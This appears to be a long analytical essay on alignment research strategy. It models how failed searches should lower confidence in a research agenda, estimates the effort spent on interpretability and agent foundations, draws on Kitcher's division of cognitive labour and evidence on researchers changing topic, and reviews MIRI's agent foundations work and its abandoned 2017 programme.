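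The log-uniform and gamma models are more similar than they look. Cotton-Barratt compares his log-uniform model with a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. In the Pareto model, the chance of success from one more unit of effort is α/z, where z is the effort already spent and α is a constant. The gamma model gives nearly the same result once t is much larger than b, with a in place of α. In the log-uniform model the chance is 1/(z·ln(M/z)), where M is the greatest plausible difficulty. In all three models, the chance is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent, and the main difference is the multiplier. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can guess M more easily than α. That seems right for a problem like fusion, but for alignment M is hard to separate from the possibility that there is no solution.

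### Adding the chance of no solution

When a reader asked about impossible tasks, Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on a problem is the probability that it is solvable, multiplied by the value of working on it if it were certainly solvable. This is correct as long as the probability is current, because failed searches lower it.

Suppose there was a 0.5 chance at the start that no solution exists, and that the other 0.5 was spread evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 100,000 researcher-years. After 100 researcher-years without success, three of the five orders of magnitude remain, so the chance that a solution exists is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. The chance of success in the next doubling is then 3.8%, compared with 10% if a solution were certain to exist. After 1,000 researcher-years, the chance that a solution exists is 0.29, so the chance of success is 4.3% rather than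 15% for the next doubling, and 0.6% rather than 2% for the next 100 researcher-years. Someone who kept using the original 0.5 would put the doubling after 1,000 at 7.5%, almost twice the correct figure. The chance of success in the next doubling still rises as the search continues, but it never exceeds 6%.

The table gives all three models the same 0.5 chance of no solution. The known rate is 0.01, and the unknown rate has a = 1 and b = 100, so its mean is also 0.01.

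| Model | Chance a solution exists after 100 failed researcher-years | After 1,000 | Chance the next 100 succeed, after 100 have failed | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 17% | 0.003% |
| Unknown rate | 0.33 | 0.08 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Log-uniform difficulty | 0.38 | 0.29 | 3.8% | 0.6% |

After 1,000 researcher-years of failed search, the probability that a solution exists differs by more than a factor of three between the unknown-rate and log-uniform models. The chance of finding one in the next 100 researcher-years is almost the same in both, because in the unknown-rate model a solution is less likely to exist but easier to find if it does. The match is this close only by coincidence, but people who disagree about whether a problem is hopeless may still agree on the value of another year of work.

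Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's post imagined an engineer who thinks a bridge design has a 25% chance of being possible and plans to lower that estimate to below 10% after a certain time without success. With the settings in the table, the estimate takes 110 researcher-years to fall from 25% to 10% if the success rate is known, 200 if it is unknown, and about 2,150 if the difficulty is log-uniform. The argument that "we would have found it by now" is therefore strong only if the person making it can defend a success rate.

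For alignment, the log-uniform model with some probability on "no solution" is probably the easiest to defend. Nobody has measured the success rate, the work builds on itself to some extent, and people who know the field disagree about its difficulty by orders of magnitude. But Cotton-Barratt supports the model with an argument from ignorance rather than data on solved problems, and his update assumes that researchers would recognise success. A model with an unknown success rate better describes an agenda that keeps applying one technique to new cases.

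### Counting the effort already spent

All three models use the effort so far as an input, but nobody has kept a record of it. The published counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), the number of full-time researchers who would work the same total hours as the group.

One set comes from an annual survey of the field. The first edition, Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, covers 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) followed, and the survey's website has a separate entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). The other set comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), for which McAleese listed organisations, assigned each to one category, and estimated its number of staff from its website.

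| Line of research | Estimated FTEs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability, 2023 | "80?" | Gavin |
| Interpretability, 2024 | 100+ | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* |
| Reverse engineering of networks, 2025 | 100–200 | Arb Research |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders, 2025 | 50–100 | Arb Research |
| Pragmatic interpretability, 2025 | 30–60 | Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety |
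| Interpretability organisations, September 2025 | 122 | Added up from McAleese |
| Agent foundations organisations, September 2025 | 8, plus 10 at MIRI until 2024 | Added up from McAleese |

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations itself, but it does for three neighbouring lines of theory: 1–10 full-time equivalents for research on whether an AI that modifies itself would keep its goals, 1–10 for a theory of how minds form concepts, and 3 for a mathematical theory of learning agents.

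These numbers are rough. The 2025 reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that three papers listed under an unrelated agenda had titles that a language model seemed to have invented. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed 1–10 FTEs for the agent foundations group Dovetail. A member of the group commented that the average for that year was 2, while McAleese lists 5 a year later. McAleese's interpretability total includes all 40 people he lists at Anthropic, although Anthropic also does other safety research, and excludes Google DeepMind, which he files under miscellaneous research. An academic commenter told him that counting staff at safety organisations probably misses many people who work on safety elsewhere.

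Turning headcounts into researcher-years requires another guess, about how large each organisation was in the past. If every organisation on McAleese's list had kept its listed size since it was founded, agent foundations would have used about 270 researcher-years and interpretability about 280. The totals are close because this counts MIRI's ten people from 2000, while most of the interpretability groups date from 2022 or later. MIRI probably had fewer than ten researchers in its early years. If it had ten for only its last decade, the agent foundations total is about 130. For interpretability, the annual surveys suggest roughly 300 to 500 researcher-years for 2023 to 2025 alone. At the 2025 headcounts, interpretability would add another 100 researcher-years in about ten months, while agent foundations would need more than twelve years.

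How much this uncertainty matters depends on the model. With the illustrative settings used above, if the success rate is known, the chance of a solution is 0.21 after 130 researcher-years and 0.06 after 270. In the log-uniform model, the chances are 0.37 and 0.34. So a rough count of researcher-years is good enough if the difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

### Duplicated effort

Only independent work counts in the models, and researchers often duplicate each other. Suppose a field has 50 promising directions, and 100 researchers each pick one at random for a year. They will cover about 43 of the 50. If another 100 researchers do the same without knowing what the first group tried, they will add only about 6 more. Fashion increases the duplication. If 80 of the first 100 choose the five most popular directions and the other 20 choose at random among the rest, the 100 will cover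 only about 21.

A second team working in the same direction may still catch a mistake that the first one made, so 100 researcher-years by headcount could be equivalent to between about 20 and nearly 100 researcher-years of independent search. Few fields record enough about who tried what to narrow this range.

If past work involved a lot of duplication, future work is more likely to succeed, provided that researchers spread it over new directions. Suppose the first 100 researcher-years were equivalent to only 20 independent ones. The next 100 would then raise the effective total from 20 to 120. In the log-uniform model, with M still at 100,000 and a solution sure to exist, those next 100 would have a 21% chance of success, compared with 10% if all the earlier work had been independent.

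### Failures that nobody publishes

Some effort is never recorded publicly. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", and his survey left out secret work. MIRI, for example, had a policy of not publishing some of its research. Headcounts include the staff who do such work but don't show what they tried. They also miss the student who spends six months on an idea, gives up and moves to another field.

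Unreported failures make an agenda look more promising than it is. If the record shows 100 researcher-years of failure but the true figure is 300, the chance of a solution under the known-rate model should be 0.05, not 0.27. The log-uniform estimate again changes less, from 0.38 to 0.34. Unreported failures also waste future effort, because newcomers can't avoid dead ends that nobody has described.

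Researchers have a reason not to report failures, at least in economics. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked economists to judge descriptions of studies that were identical except for the main finding. One version reported a large, statistically significant effect, and the other reported no significant effect (a null result). Both versions had the same standard error, so the estimates were equally precise, according to the team's VoxEU summary, *Null result penalty*. The economists estimated how likely a particular journal was to publish the study and rated its quality and importance.

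Researchers in the study judged the null results less publishable, lower in quality and less important. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students. It was larger when experts had predicted a big effect. The working-paper version, *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), also reports a larger penalty when the description gave p-values rather than standard errors.

Some of this could be reasonable, because a surprising failure is also evidence of a weak method. But the economists also rated the null results as less precisely estimated, although the descriptions gave the same precision for null and non-null results. This mistake would lead researchers to dismiss good searches because they failed.

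The experiment measured opinions about economics papers, not decisions about alignment research, much of which appears in blog posts that need no editor's approval. A null result is also narrower than a failed research agenda. Chopra and colleagues think their findings support pre-results review, in which reviewers judge a study's question and design before anyone knows the results. An alignment funder could do something similar by estimating d, the chance that a project would find a solution if one exists, before the project starts, so that the outcome can't influence the estimate.

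## How much effort to move

A long failed search lowers the probability that an agenda contains a solution, but that alone doesn't justify leaving it, because the alternatives may be worse. The decision depends on what additional effort would achieve on that agenda and on the alternatives.

### The next unit of effort

In the search model Stone and colleagues describe, planners divide a fixed number of hours among the cells and plan again after each failure.

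The same reasoning gives a rule for agendas. Let p be the current probability that an agenda contains a solution, λ the rate at which a unit of effort would find it if it's there, and c the cost of a unit. A little more money spent on that agenda then buys success at a rate of

p × λ / c

If this figure is higher for agenda B than for agenda A, moving a little money from A to B raises the overall chance of success. So the next unit of money should go wherever the figure is highest, and a plan that funds both agendas can be best only if their figures are equal. Failure lowers p for the agenda researchers are searching, so its figure falls until it equals another agenda's.

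Suppose agenda A has a prior probability of 0.3 of containing a solution, agenda B has 0.1, and at most one of them contains a solution. Both have the same cost and, if they contain a solution, the same discovery rate of 0.1 per unit of effort, where a unit might be ten researcher-years or a hundred. A starts out three times as likely as B to contain a solution, so researchers should work only on A at first. After z failed units, A's weight (its probability before renormalizing) is 0.3 × e^(−0.1z), which equals B's 0.1 when z is ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11. Each agenda then has a probability of 0.125, and the probability that neither contains a solution is 0.75. From then on, researchers should split their effort equally, because extra failed work on either agenda would push its probability below the other's.

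After 11 units of unsuccessful effort on A, its share of new effort therefore falls from 100% to 50%. A keeps half because it is still as promising as B. The table compares four ways of allocating 30 units.

| Plan | Units on A | Units on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 20.5 | 9.5 | 0.323 |
| Split equally from the start | 15 | 15 | 0.311 |
| Stay with A throughout | 30 | 0 | 0.285 |
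| Leave A for B after 11 units | 11 | 19 | 0.285 |

Abandoning A at the moment B catches up is exactly as bad as never leaving A. The two agendas are equally promising at that point, so putting all the remaining effort into either one gives the same result.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher found the same division by another route. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers N scientists choosing between two methods with the same responsiveness to effort, k, and prospects p₁ and p₂. The best number to assign to the first method is

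n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With N = 30, k = 0.1 and prospects of p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.1, n is 20.5. Under the formula, a split is worthwhile only when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, so a larger workforce (N), a faster response to effort (k) or a smaller gap between the methods' prospects favours dividing the field.

### When the assumptions fail

Cost matters as much as probability. If B cost half as much per unit, A's lead would last only 4 units instead of 11.

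The figure of 11 also depends on assuming, as Kitcher does, that the two agendas can't both contain a solution. If their chances are independent, A's failures don't raise B's probability, so A's probability has to fall to 0.1 to match B's, which takes 13.5 units.

A shared premise delays the move further. Suppose that both agendas depend on an idea with a 0.5 chance of being right. If it is right, A contains a solution with probability 0.6 and B, independently, with probability 0.2, so the priors are still 0.3 and 0.1. All the effort now stays on A for about 18 units, because A's failures also lower the probability that B contains a solution. By then, the probability for each agenda has fallen to 0.067. An unrelated third agenda with a prior of 0.08 would have overtaken both before that. When a field's agendas share assumptions, a failure in one is therefore a reason to consider agendas that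 don't share them.

Uncertainty about the rates, by contrast, is a reason to move some effort sooner. Suppose each rate has a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 10, which keeps the mean at 0.1. Failure on A now lowers both the probability that a solution is there and the estimate of how fast the method would find it, so B catches up after 7 units. A then gets 63% of new effort rather than half, because its method may just be slow. Researchers who doubt their method should therefore diversify sooner but keep more people on the original agenda afterwards.

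The rule can go badly wrong if returns do not diminish steadily. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people works on them, then improve quickly, then level off. Suppose there are 100 researchers, each method needs 40 of them to reach its full potential, and at full potential A has a 0.3 chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance. On Kitcher's curve, if all 100 work on A, 60 of them add nothing. Yet the first person to move to B would have only a 0.0002 chance of success there, while twenty people moving together would have a 0.05 chance. Comparing agendas one researcher at a time can therefore keep a small agenda from ever growing.

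McAleese's 2025 list gives eight current staff for agent foundations. If the work needs a critical mass of researchers, eight may be too few to make progress, and their failure would be weak evidence against the agenda. But nobody has shown that it does need one, and people can make the same excuse for any struggling agenda.

### The cost of changing agenda

The calculation so far leaves out the time researchers need to learn a new field, which may be years. Someone with m working years left who needs r of them to retrain can contribute only m − r years to the new agenda, so moving is worthwhile only if the new agenda's figure is at least m/(m − r) times the old one's. If retraining takes two years, B has to look 25% better than A for someone with ten years left, and twice as good for someone with four. In the original example, these thresholds would delay the move from 11 failed units to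 13 and 18, respectively.

There is evidence that researchers' work has less impact when they change topic. A study published in *Nature* in 2025, first circulated as *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured how far new work departs from a researcher's earlier work and found that impact declines as the distance grows, a pattern it calls the pivot penalty. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent reviewer of the earlier version praises the strength of its data and its broad applicability, but raises several other possible explanations. For example, rewards for work in a new area may take longer to arrive, and journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also thinks the study explores the benefits of pivoting too little, and questions its use of journals rather than fields.

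People also choose when to pivot. Some leave a topic because their work there has stalled, and they might have done poorly had they stayed. The observed gap in performance between work near a researcher's earlier topics and work far from them therefore doesn't measure how much a given researcher would lose by moving.

Part of the penalty seems to apply even to people who have had little time to build expertise or a reputation anywhere. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they come from another discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline appears to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. So the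 penalty probably comes from both missing skills and the doubts of people who judge newcomers. An alignment organisation that wants people to change agenda could reduce the doubts fairly easily by having someone established in the new agenda vouch for them, but they would still need time to acquire the missing skills.

*Become a better you* (2021) used the subject codes on physics papers to measure how much individual physicists had changed direction. Those who changed more were more likely to gain citations, but there was no such relation with productivity. The analysis includes only physicists who had published enough in their new area, so it leaves out anyone who tried to move and failed. The results therefore describe successful movers, and a researcher deciding whether to move doesn't yet know if they will be one.

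None of these studies gives a value of r for alignment. They measure citations, admissions and degrees, while the rule depends on the chance of finding a solution, and a paper can be widely cited without bringing one closer. They also compare a new area with an old one that may still be productive. Staying is a worse option for someone whose agenda has failed for a decade than it was for most of the scientists in the data. The reasonable lesson is that established researchers should move only when B has a clear lead.

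Newcomers have to train in something anyway, so they avoid much of the effort of switching agendas. A growing field can therefore change its balance quickly by directing recruits to the neglected agenda while established researchers stay where they are. In a field that isn't growing, some established researchers have to switch.

### Who should move

Researchers also differ in how good they would be at each agenda. Suppose Alice would add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success if she worked on A and 0.2 if she worked on B, while Bob would add 0.1 to either. If the field needs one of them on each, Alice should stay on A and Bob should move to B, for a total of 0.5 points. The reverse assignment gives 0.3. Bob should move even though Alice is better at B, because moving would halve her contribution and leave his unchanged.

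Comparative advantage makes general advice hard to apply. Google DeepMind's advice, for instance, is for the marginal researcher, the next person to choose an agenda. Someone with ten years of specialised experience may be right to choose differently.

### Deadlines

Alignment work may also have a deadline, since a solution helps only if it arrives before people build systems that need it. A deadline doesn't change the plan in the original example, because the rule of always taking the most promising unit next gives the best chance of success by any date the search might have to stop.

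A deadline changes the choice when an agenda needs time before it can produce anything. Suppose agenda A yields one point of success per year, starting now, and agenda B needs six years of groundwork but then yields three points per year. With T years left, A is worth T points and B is worth 3(T − 6), so B is better when T is more than 9. People who expect the deadline in five years should work on A, and people who expect it in twenty should work on B, even if they agree about everything else.

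If both dates seem equally likely, A is worth 12.5 points on average. B is worth nothing in the short case and 42 points in the long one, or 21 on average, so it is the better choice despite a 50% chance that its work comes too late. With a 90% chance of the five-year deadline, A would be better, averaging 6.5 points to B's 4.2. A slow agenda can therefore be worth funding if it is likely enough that there will be time for it. MIRI shifted from technical research to policy work partly because of a judgement about how much time was left.

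The agendas' effects on each other can also matter. If the deadline is close, a result from A that delays it or makes early systems somewhat safer could give B the years it needs. The calculation above treats T as fixed, so it leaves out this benefit.

### Information from another attempt

The rule includes only the chance that the next unit of effort will lead to a solution. Working on an agenda can also show whether it deserves more effort, and that information sometimes justifies accepting a lower chance of immediate success.

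Suppose a team has ten years, and a familiar agenda offers a 2% chance of success each year. An untried agenda has a 10% chance of being good. If it is good, it offers a 10% chance of success each year, and otherwise it is worthless. Its chance of success in the first year is only 1%, so the rule ranks it second. But suppose one year's work on it would show clearly whether it is good. If the team tries it for a year, then stays if it is good and returns to the familiar agenda if it isn't, the chance of success over the ten years is 21%, compared with 18% for staying with the familiar agenda throughout.

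The gain depends on the year producing a clear sign of whether the untried agenda is good. If the team learns only that it hasn't found a solution yet, that agenda still has about a 9% chance of being good, so the team should return to the familiar one, and the year was mostly wasted. The team's overall chance is then 17%. This is a reason to prefer new projects with early tests, and to be sceptical when "we need to explore more" is used to justify a project whose failure would be as hard to interpret as the last one's.

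The same applies to returning to an old agenda. Trying the same method again usually reveals little, but an attempt designed to test the method may be worthwhile even if it has almost no chance of finding a solution itself.

### Partial results

Work that doesn't find a solution may still be useful, as when a tool for inspecting networks helps people catch ordinary faults. Let V be the value of a full solution and u the expected value of the by-products of one unit of effort. The figure to compare becomes

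(p × λ × V + u) / c

The first term falls as the search continues to fail, but u may not. Suppose a full solution is worth 100 and each unit of work on A yields by-products worth 0.5, while B yields none. In the original example, all the effort then stays on A for about 16 units instead of 11. After a long enough failure, u could be most of the reason to work on an agenda.

Useful by-products can be a good reason to continue an agenda, but they are not the reason it began. If a team now justifies its work by its by-products, a funder should compare it with other ways of producing useful tools, including ones that nobody proposed as a solution to alignment. Teams also tend to be the main judges of how useful their own by-products are, so u is easy to inflate.

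### One researcher and the whole field

The rule divides a field's total effort, but no individual controls that total. Kitcher illustrates the problem with a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography gives an individual a better chance than guessing and building models, so each chemist reasonably chooses crystallography. Nobody tries model-building, the only method that would have worked, and they never find the structure.

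He contrasts high-minded chemists, who all choose the better method, with chemists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. When effort finds answers quickly, competition leads about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of N scientists to use the first method, where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' prospects of success. With prospects of 0.3 and 0.1 and a hundred scientists, about 75 use the first method and 25 use the second. At a rate of 0.1 per scientist, this division gives a 0.392 chance of success. The best division, about 55 and 45, gives 0.398, and putting everyone on the better method gives 0.300.

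Competition may also fail to move anyone to the second method if that method needs a critical mass, because a researcher who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can move a whole group at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) gives a related account of the priority rule, the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery. He treats the rule, like any reward scheme in science, as a way to allocate resources among research programmes, and argues that in some situations it does this especially well. But according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave quite differently, and they conclude that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

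Kitcher's model, in which competition draws scientists out of crowded methods, is more doubtful for alignment. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so the prize goes to someone who has succeeded. Alignment researchers mostly earn jobs and reputation long before anyone can tell whether their agenda will succeed. These rewards may go to the most fashionable work, so competition for them could draw people into a crowded agenda. The scientists in the model also need to know roughly how many people work on each method and how well it responds to effort, and the existing counts for alignment are poor.

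Researchers with different priors can spread across approaches without a prize as an incentive. If some start with 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and others start with the reverse, each group can work on what it thinks best and the field covers both. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. He may have been wrong to believe the theory on the evidence at the time, but geology was better off because he and a few others continued.

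An enthusiast who still gives an agenda a probability of 0.47 after a failed search can reasonably keep working on it, even if most colleagues put the probability at 0.04. But not every stubborn minority is useful. If ninety people are enthusiasts and ten are critics, they will split 90–10 whatever the best division is. Researchers who copied their priors from the same few essays may not disagree enough to split at all.

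People can also work on an agenda that they think is less likely to succeed because too few others are trying it. Kitcher regards this as rational only for someone who cares about what the community achieves, rather than what they personally get right. Someone who stays for this reason doesn't have to exaggerate their confidence in the agenda. They can say, "I think this is 5% likely to work, and three people should be working on it."

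Institutions can also help divide effort among research agendas. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science may play a major role in the outcome, which doesn't depend only on an invisible hand. A funder who supports several agendas can apply the rule directly and pay for retraining that individuals might not be able to afford.

### How far researchers change their minds

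All of this assumes researchers lower their probabilities by about the right amount. The best test comes from psychology, where large teams have repeated well-known experiments and often failed to reproduce the original results.

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists who read summaries of published findings and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivially small. A year to eighteen months later, they read the results of the replications and estimated both again. McDiarmid compared the new estimates with those of a Bayesian model that started from each person's own prior and assumed the replication was completely trustworthy.

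Where the model's confidence fell, the psychologists' average fell from 63% to 28%, while the model's fell to 5%. Where the model's confidence rose, the psychologists' average rose from 68% to 80%, while the model's reached 97%. Converted to odds, the psychologists' average in the first group halved about twice, while the model's halved five times.

Some of the shortfall could be sensible. A psychologist who suspects that a replication differed from the original in some important way should give it less weight. But those who rated the replication as high quality, with only minor differences from the original, still ended at 17%, while the model's figure was 4%. The model also relied on a guess about the shape of each person's prior, based on two numbers. McDiarmid calculates that the psychologists' updates would be correct if their priors were about 2.75 times narrower, and thinks this unlikely.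 The participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and moved further than they normally would.

The study found little sign that psychologists were protecting favourite theories. Those more invested in a finding lowered their confidence more on average, though slightly less than less invested colleagues with the same prior. Those who were confident in an effect were not clearly harsher about the replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result. Expertise in bias made no difference, and people who described themselves as intellectually humble updated slightly more.

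These results don't show that alignment researchers update too little. Anyone can calculate roughly how much a replication should matter from its sample size, but there is no agreed probability that a failed alignment agenda would have found a solution if one existed. If that probability is low, barely changing one's mind is correct. In addition, the psychologists were judging short summaries, mostly of other people's experiments, and the study didn't require them to change jobs.

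One part of the design would transfer well to alignment research. Before seeing any results, half of the psychologists predicted how confident they would be after possible outcomes. When the results arrived, their confidence moved at least as far as they had predicted, to 28% where they had expected 31%, and to 80% where they had expected 70%. An alignment team that estimates its detection probability before starting a project has in effect made the same kind of prediction, and the experiment gives some reason to hope that the team would update as much as it predicted.

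Updating too little may also do less harm than it seems. In the example with 30 units, a field that gave each failed unit half its proper weight would work only on A for 22 units before dividing its effort. Its chance of success would be 0.311, compared with 0.323 for a field that updated correctly and 0.285 for one that abandoned A as soon as B caught up.

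## Agent foundations at MIRI, and the verdict on the whole field

In 2020, MIRI's leaders said that the newer and mostly secret of its two research programmes had failed. The older programme, agent foundations, continued at MIRI for more than three years afterwards. This distinction is easy to miss, and it affects how far the failure should count against agent foundations. It also affects how to assess a much larger claim that MIRI's leaders went on to make, that the whole alignment field is very unlikely to succeed in time.

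MIRI (2024), in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gives approximate dates for each change of focus.

| Period | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Bringing about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and with reasoning well |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, and helping the new alignment field get started |
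| 2017–2020 | A new, engineering-heavy alignment programme |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

The first change came when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder, decided he had been wrong to assume that more intelligent systems would also be more moral. The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024.

### What agent foundations was looking for

MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, says that embedded agency had been one of the main priorities since then. Textbook models of decision-making put the agent outside its world, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and it can't hold a complete model of that world because it is smaller. It also has to reason about itself, and its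 parts may work against each other.

MIRI wanted theorems about such systems to help with what Soares calls deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. It didn't expect them to show anyone directly how to build a safe system. Soares's example of deconfusion is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were muddled about it, but a student today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares thought people were similarly muddled about concepts like "optimization" and "aiming", and that the people who eventually build very capable AI would need better ones.

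It is therefore fairer to judge agent foundations by the test Soares gives than by whether it solved alignment. He expected most of MIRI's impact to come from cases where the research led to a principled understanding that AI developers could learn and use. He compared the research at that stage to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. By the time the team left MIRI, nobody had done the equivalent for agent foundations.

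This kind of target is also hard to recognise. Soares admitted that people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. If a researcher had found the right concepts in, say, 2016, it isn't clear how anyone else would have known.

### What it found

The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it can't represent uncertainty about a calculation nobody has done. But it is sensible to give a distant digit of pi a one in ten chance of being a 7 before anyone computes it. Logical induction is an algorithm for assigning such probabilities. It treats each probability as the price of a bet on a mathematical claim and sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently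 computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Soares cared less about the algorithm than about the fact that, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of this kind. He said it had no practical use for machine learning researchers and only partly answered the question of how to reason about uncertain mathematics.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists predictions alongside later judgements, which is rare for an alignment agenda. MIRI scored progress in five areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on the largest technical result in each area that year.

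| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 judged | 2016 predicted | 2016 judged | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world one is part of) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a successor whose reasoning one can't follow in detail) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
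| Error tolerance (staying safe when the designers have made mistakes) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (telling a system what to aim for) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI scored its own progress, and by those scores half of its ten predictions were exactly right and two of the misses were underestimates. But it made the least progress on error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to the practical problem of alignment. It predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both years and got a 1 both times. If most of the difficulty lies in those two areas, logical induction brought a solution only slightly closer, which is the danger Cotton-Barratt saw in counting partial progress.

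MIRI based its low predictions for 2017 on how many researcher hours it planned to spend as well as on how hard the problems were, so they partly reflect a choice about effort. Counting every year from 2013 to 2024 as a full year of search would therefore exaggerate how much effort went into agent foundations.

The work continued on a smaller scale. In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI described some of its recent public results as relatively small. MIRI (2020) named two frameworks as its most interesting public work of that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary and a fixed channel to its environment. Instead, the boundary depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the true state of the world may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. The food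 inspector with contaminated test strips had this problem, and so does anyone trying to list all possible alignment agendas.

Good mathematicians would probably have proved interesting theorems about idealised reasoners even if agent foundations could not lead to a solution. So these theorems show that the team was capable and that some of its questions had answers, but they are only weak evidence that the answers lead to aligned AI.

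### The programme that MIRI said had failed

In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top professional Go players without any major new idea. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing to work on agent foundations.

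The most ambitious part of the new programme was to find an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for optimization. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce their errors. The alternative would be as widely applicable, but designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. Researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran the first software experiments on some alignment problems. Soares believed good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up this work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

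In 2018 he wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some of them hoped it might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. By December 2019, MIRI was reporting "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

By this Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, which is a weaker claim than saying there was nothing to find. He wasn't sure why it had failed, and suggested that MIRI might have carried the work out badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the programme, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

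His uncertainty affects what the failure can show about other research. If the cause was bad execution, the failure is little evidence about anyone else's research. If the cause was a flawed theory, the failure counts against work that relies on the same theory, including some of MIRI's own. It counts against the alignment field as a whole only if the cause was the inherent difficulty of the domain. Someone who thinks the three explanations are equally likely should therefore treat the failure as much weaker evidence about the field than someone who is certain that difficulty was to blame.

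Timing also played a part in the decision. Soares said he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

None of this was a verdict on agent foundations. MIRI said in its newsletter about the decision that it was scaling back the directions it had described in 2018, and in the full update it presented Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as work in progress. But the two programmes were related. In 2018 Soares described the new work as tackling the same sort of problem from new angles, and said that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work.

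To see how much this connection should matter, suppose both programmes depend on an idea with a 0.5 chance of being right. If it is right, each programme independently has a 0.4 chance of containing a solution, and otherwise neither does. Agent foundations then starts with a 0.20 chance of containing a solution. If the 2017 programme fails after a search that had a 0.5 chance of finding any solution it contained, the chance for agent foundations falls to 0.18. Someone who mistook this for an equally thorough failed search of agent foundations itself would lower it to 0.11.

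### Why outsiders can't tell what went wrong

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside the organization unless someone decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons. An insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to predict which insights will. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI didn't think its half-formed ideas would be much use to them.

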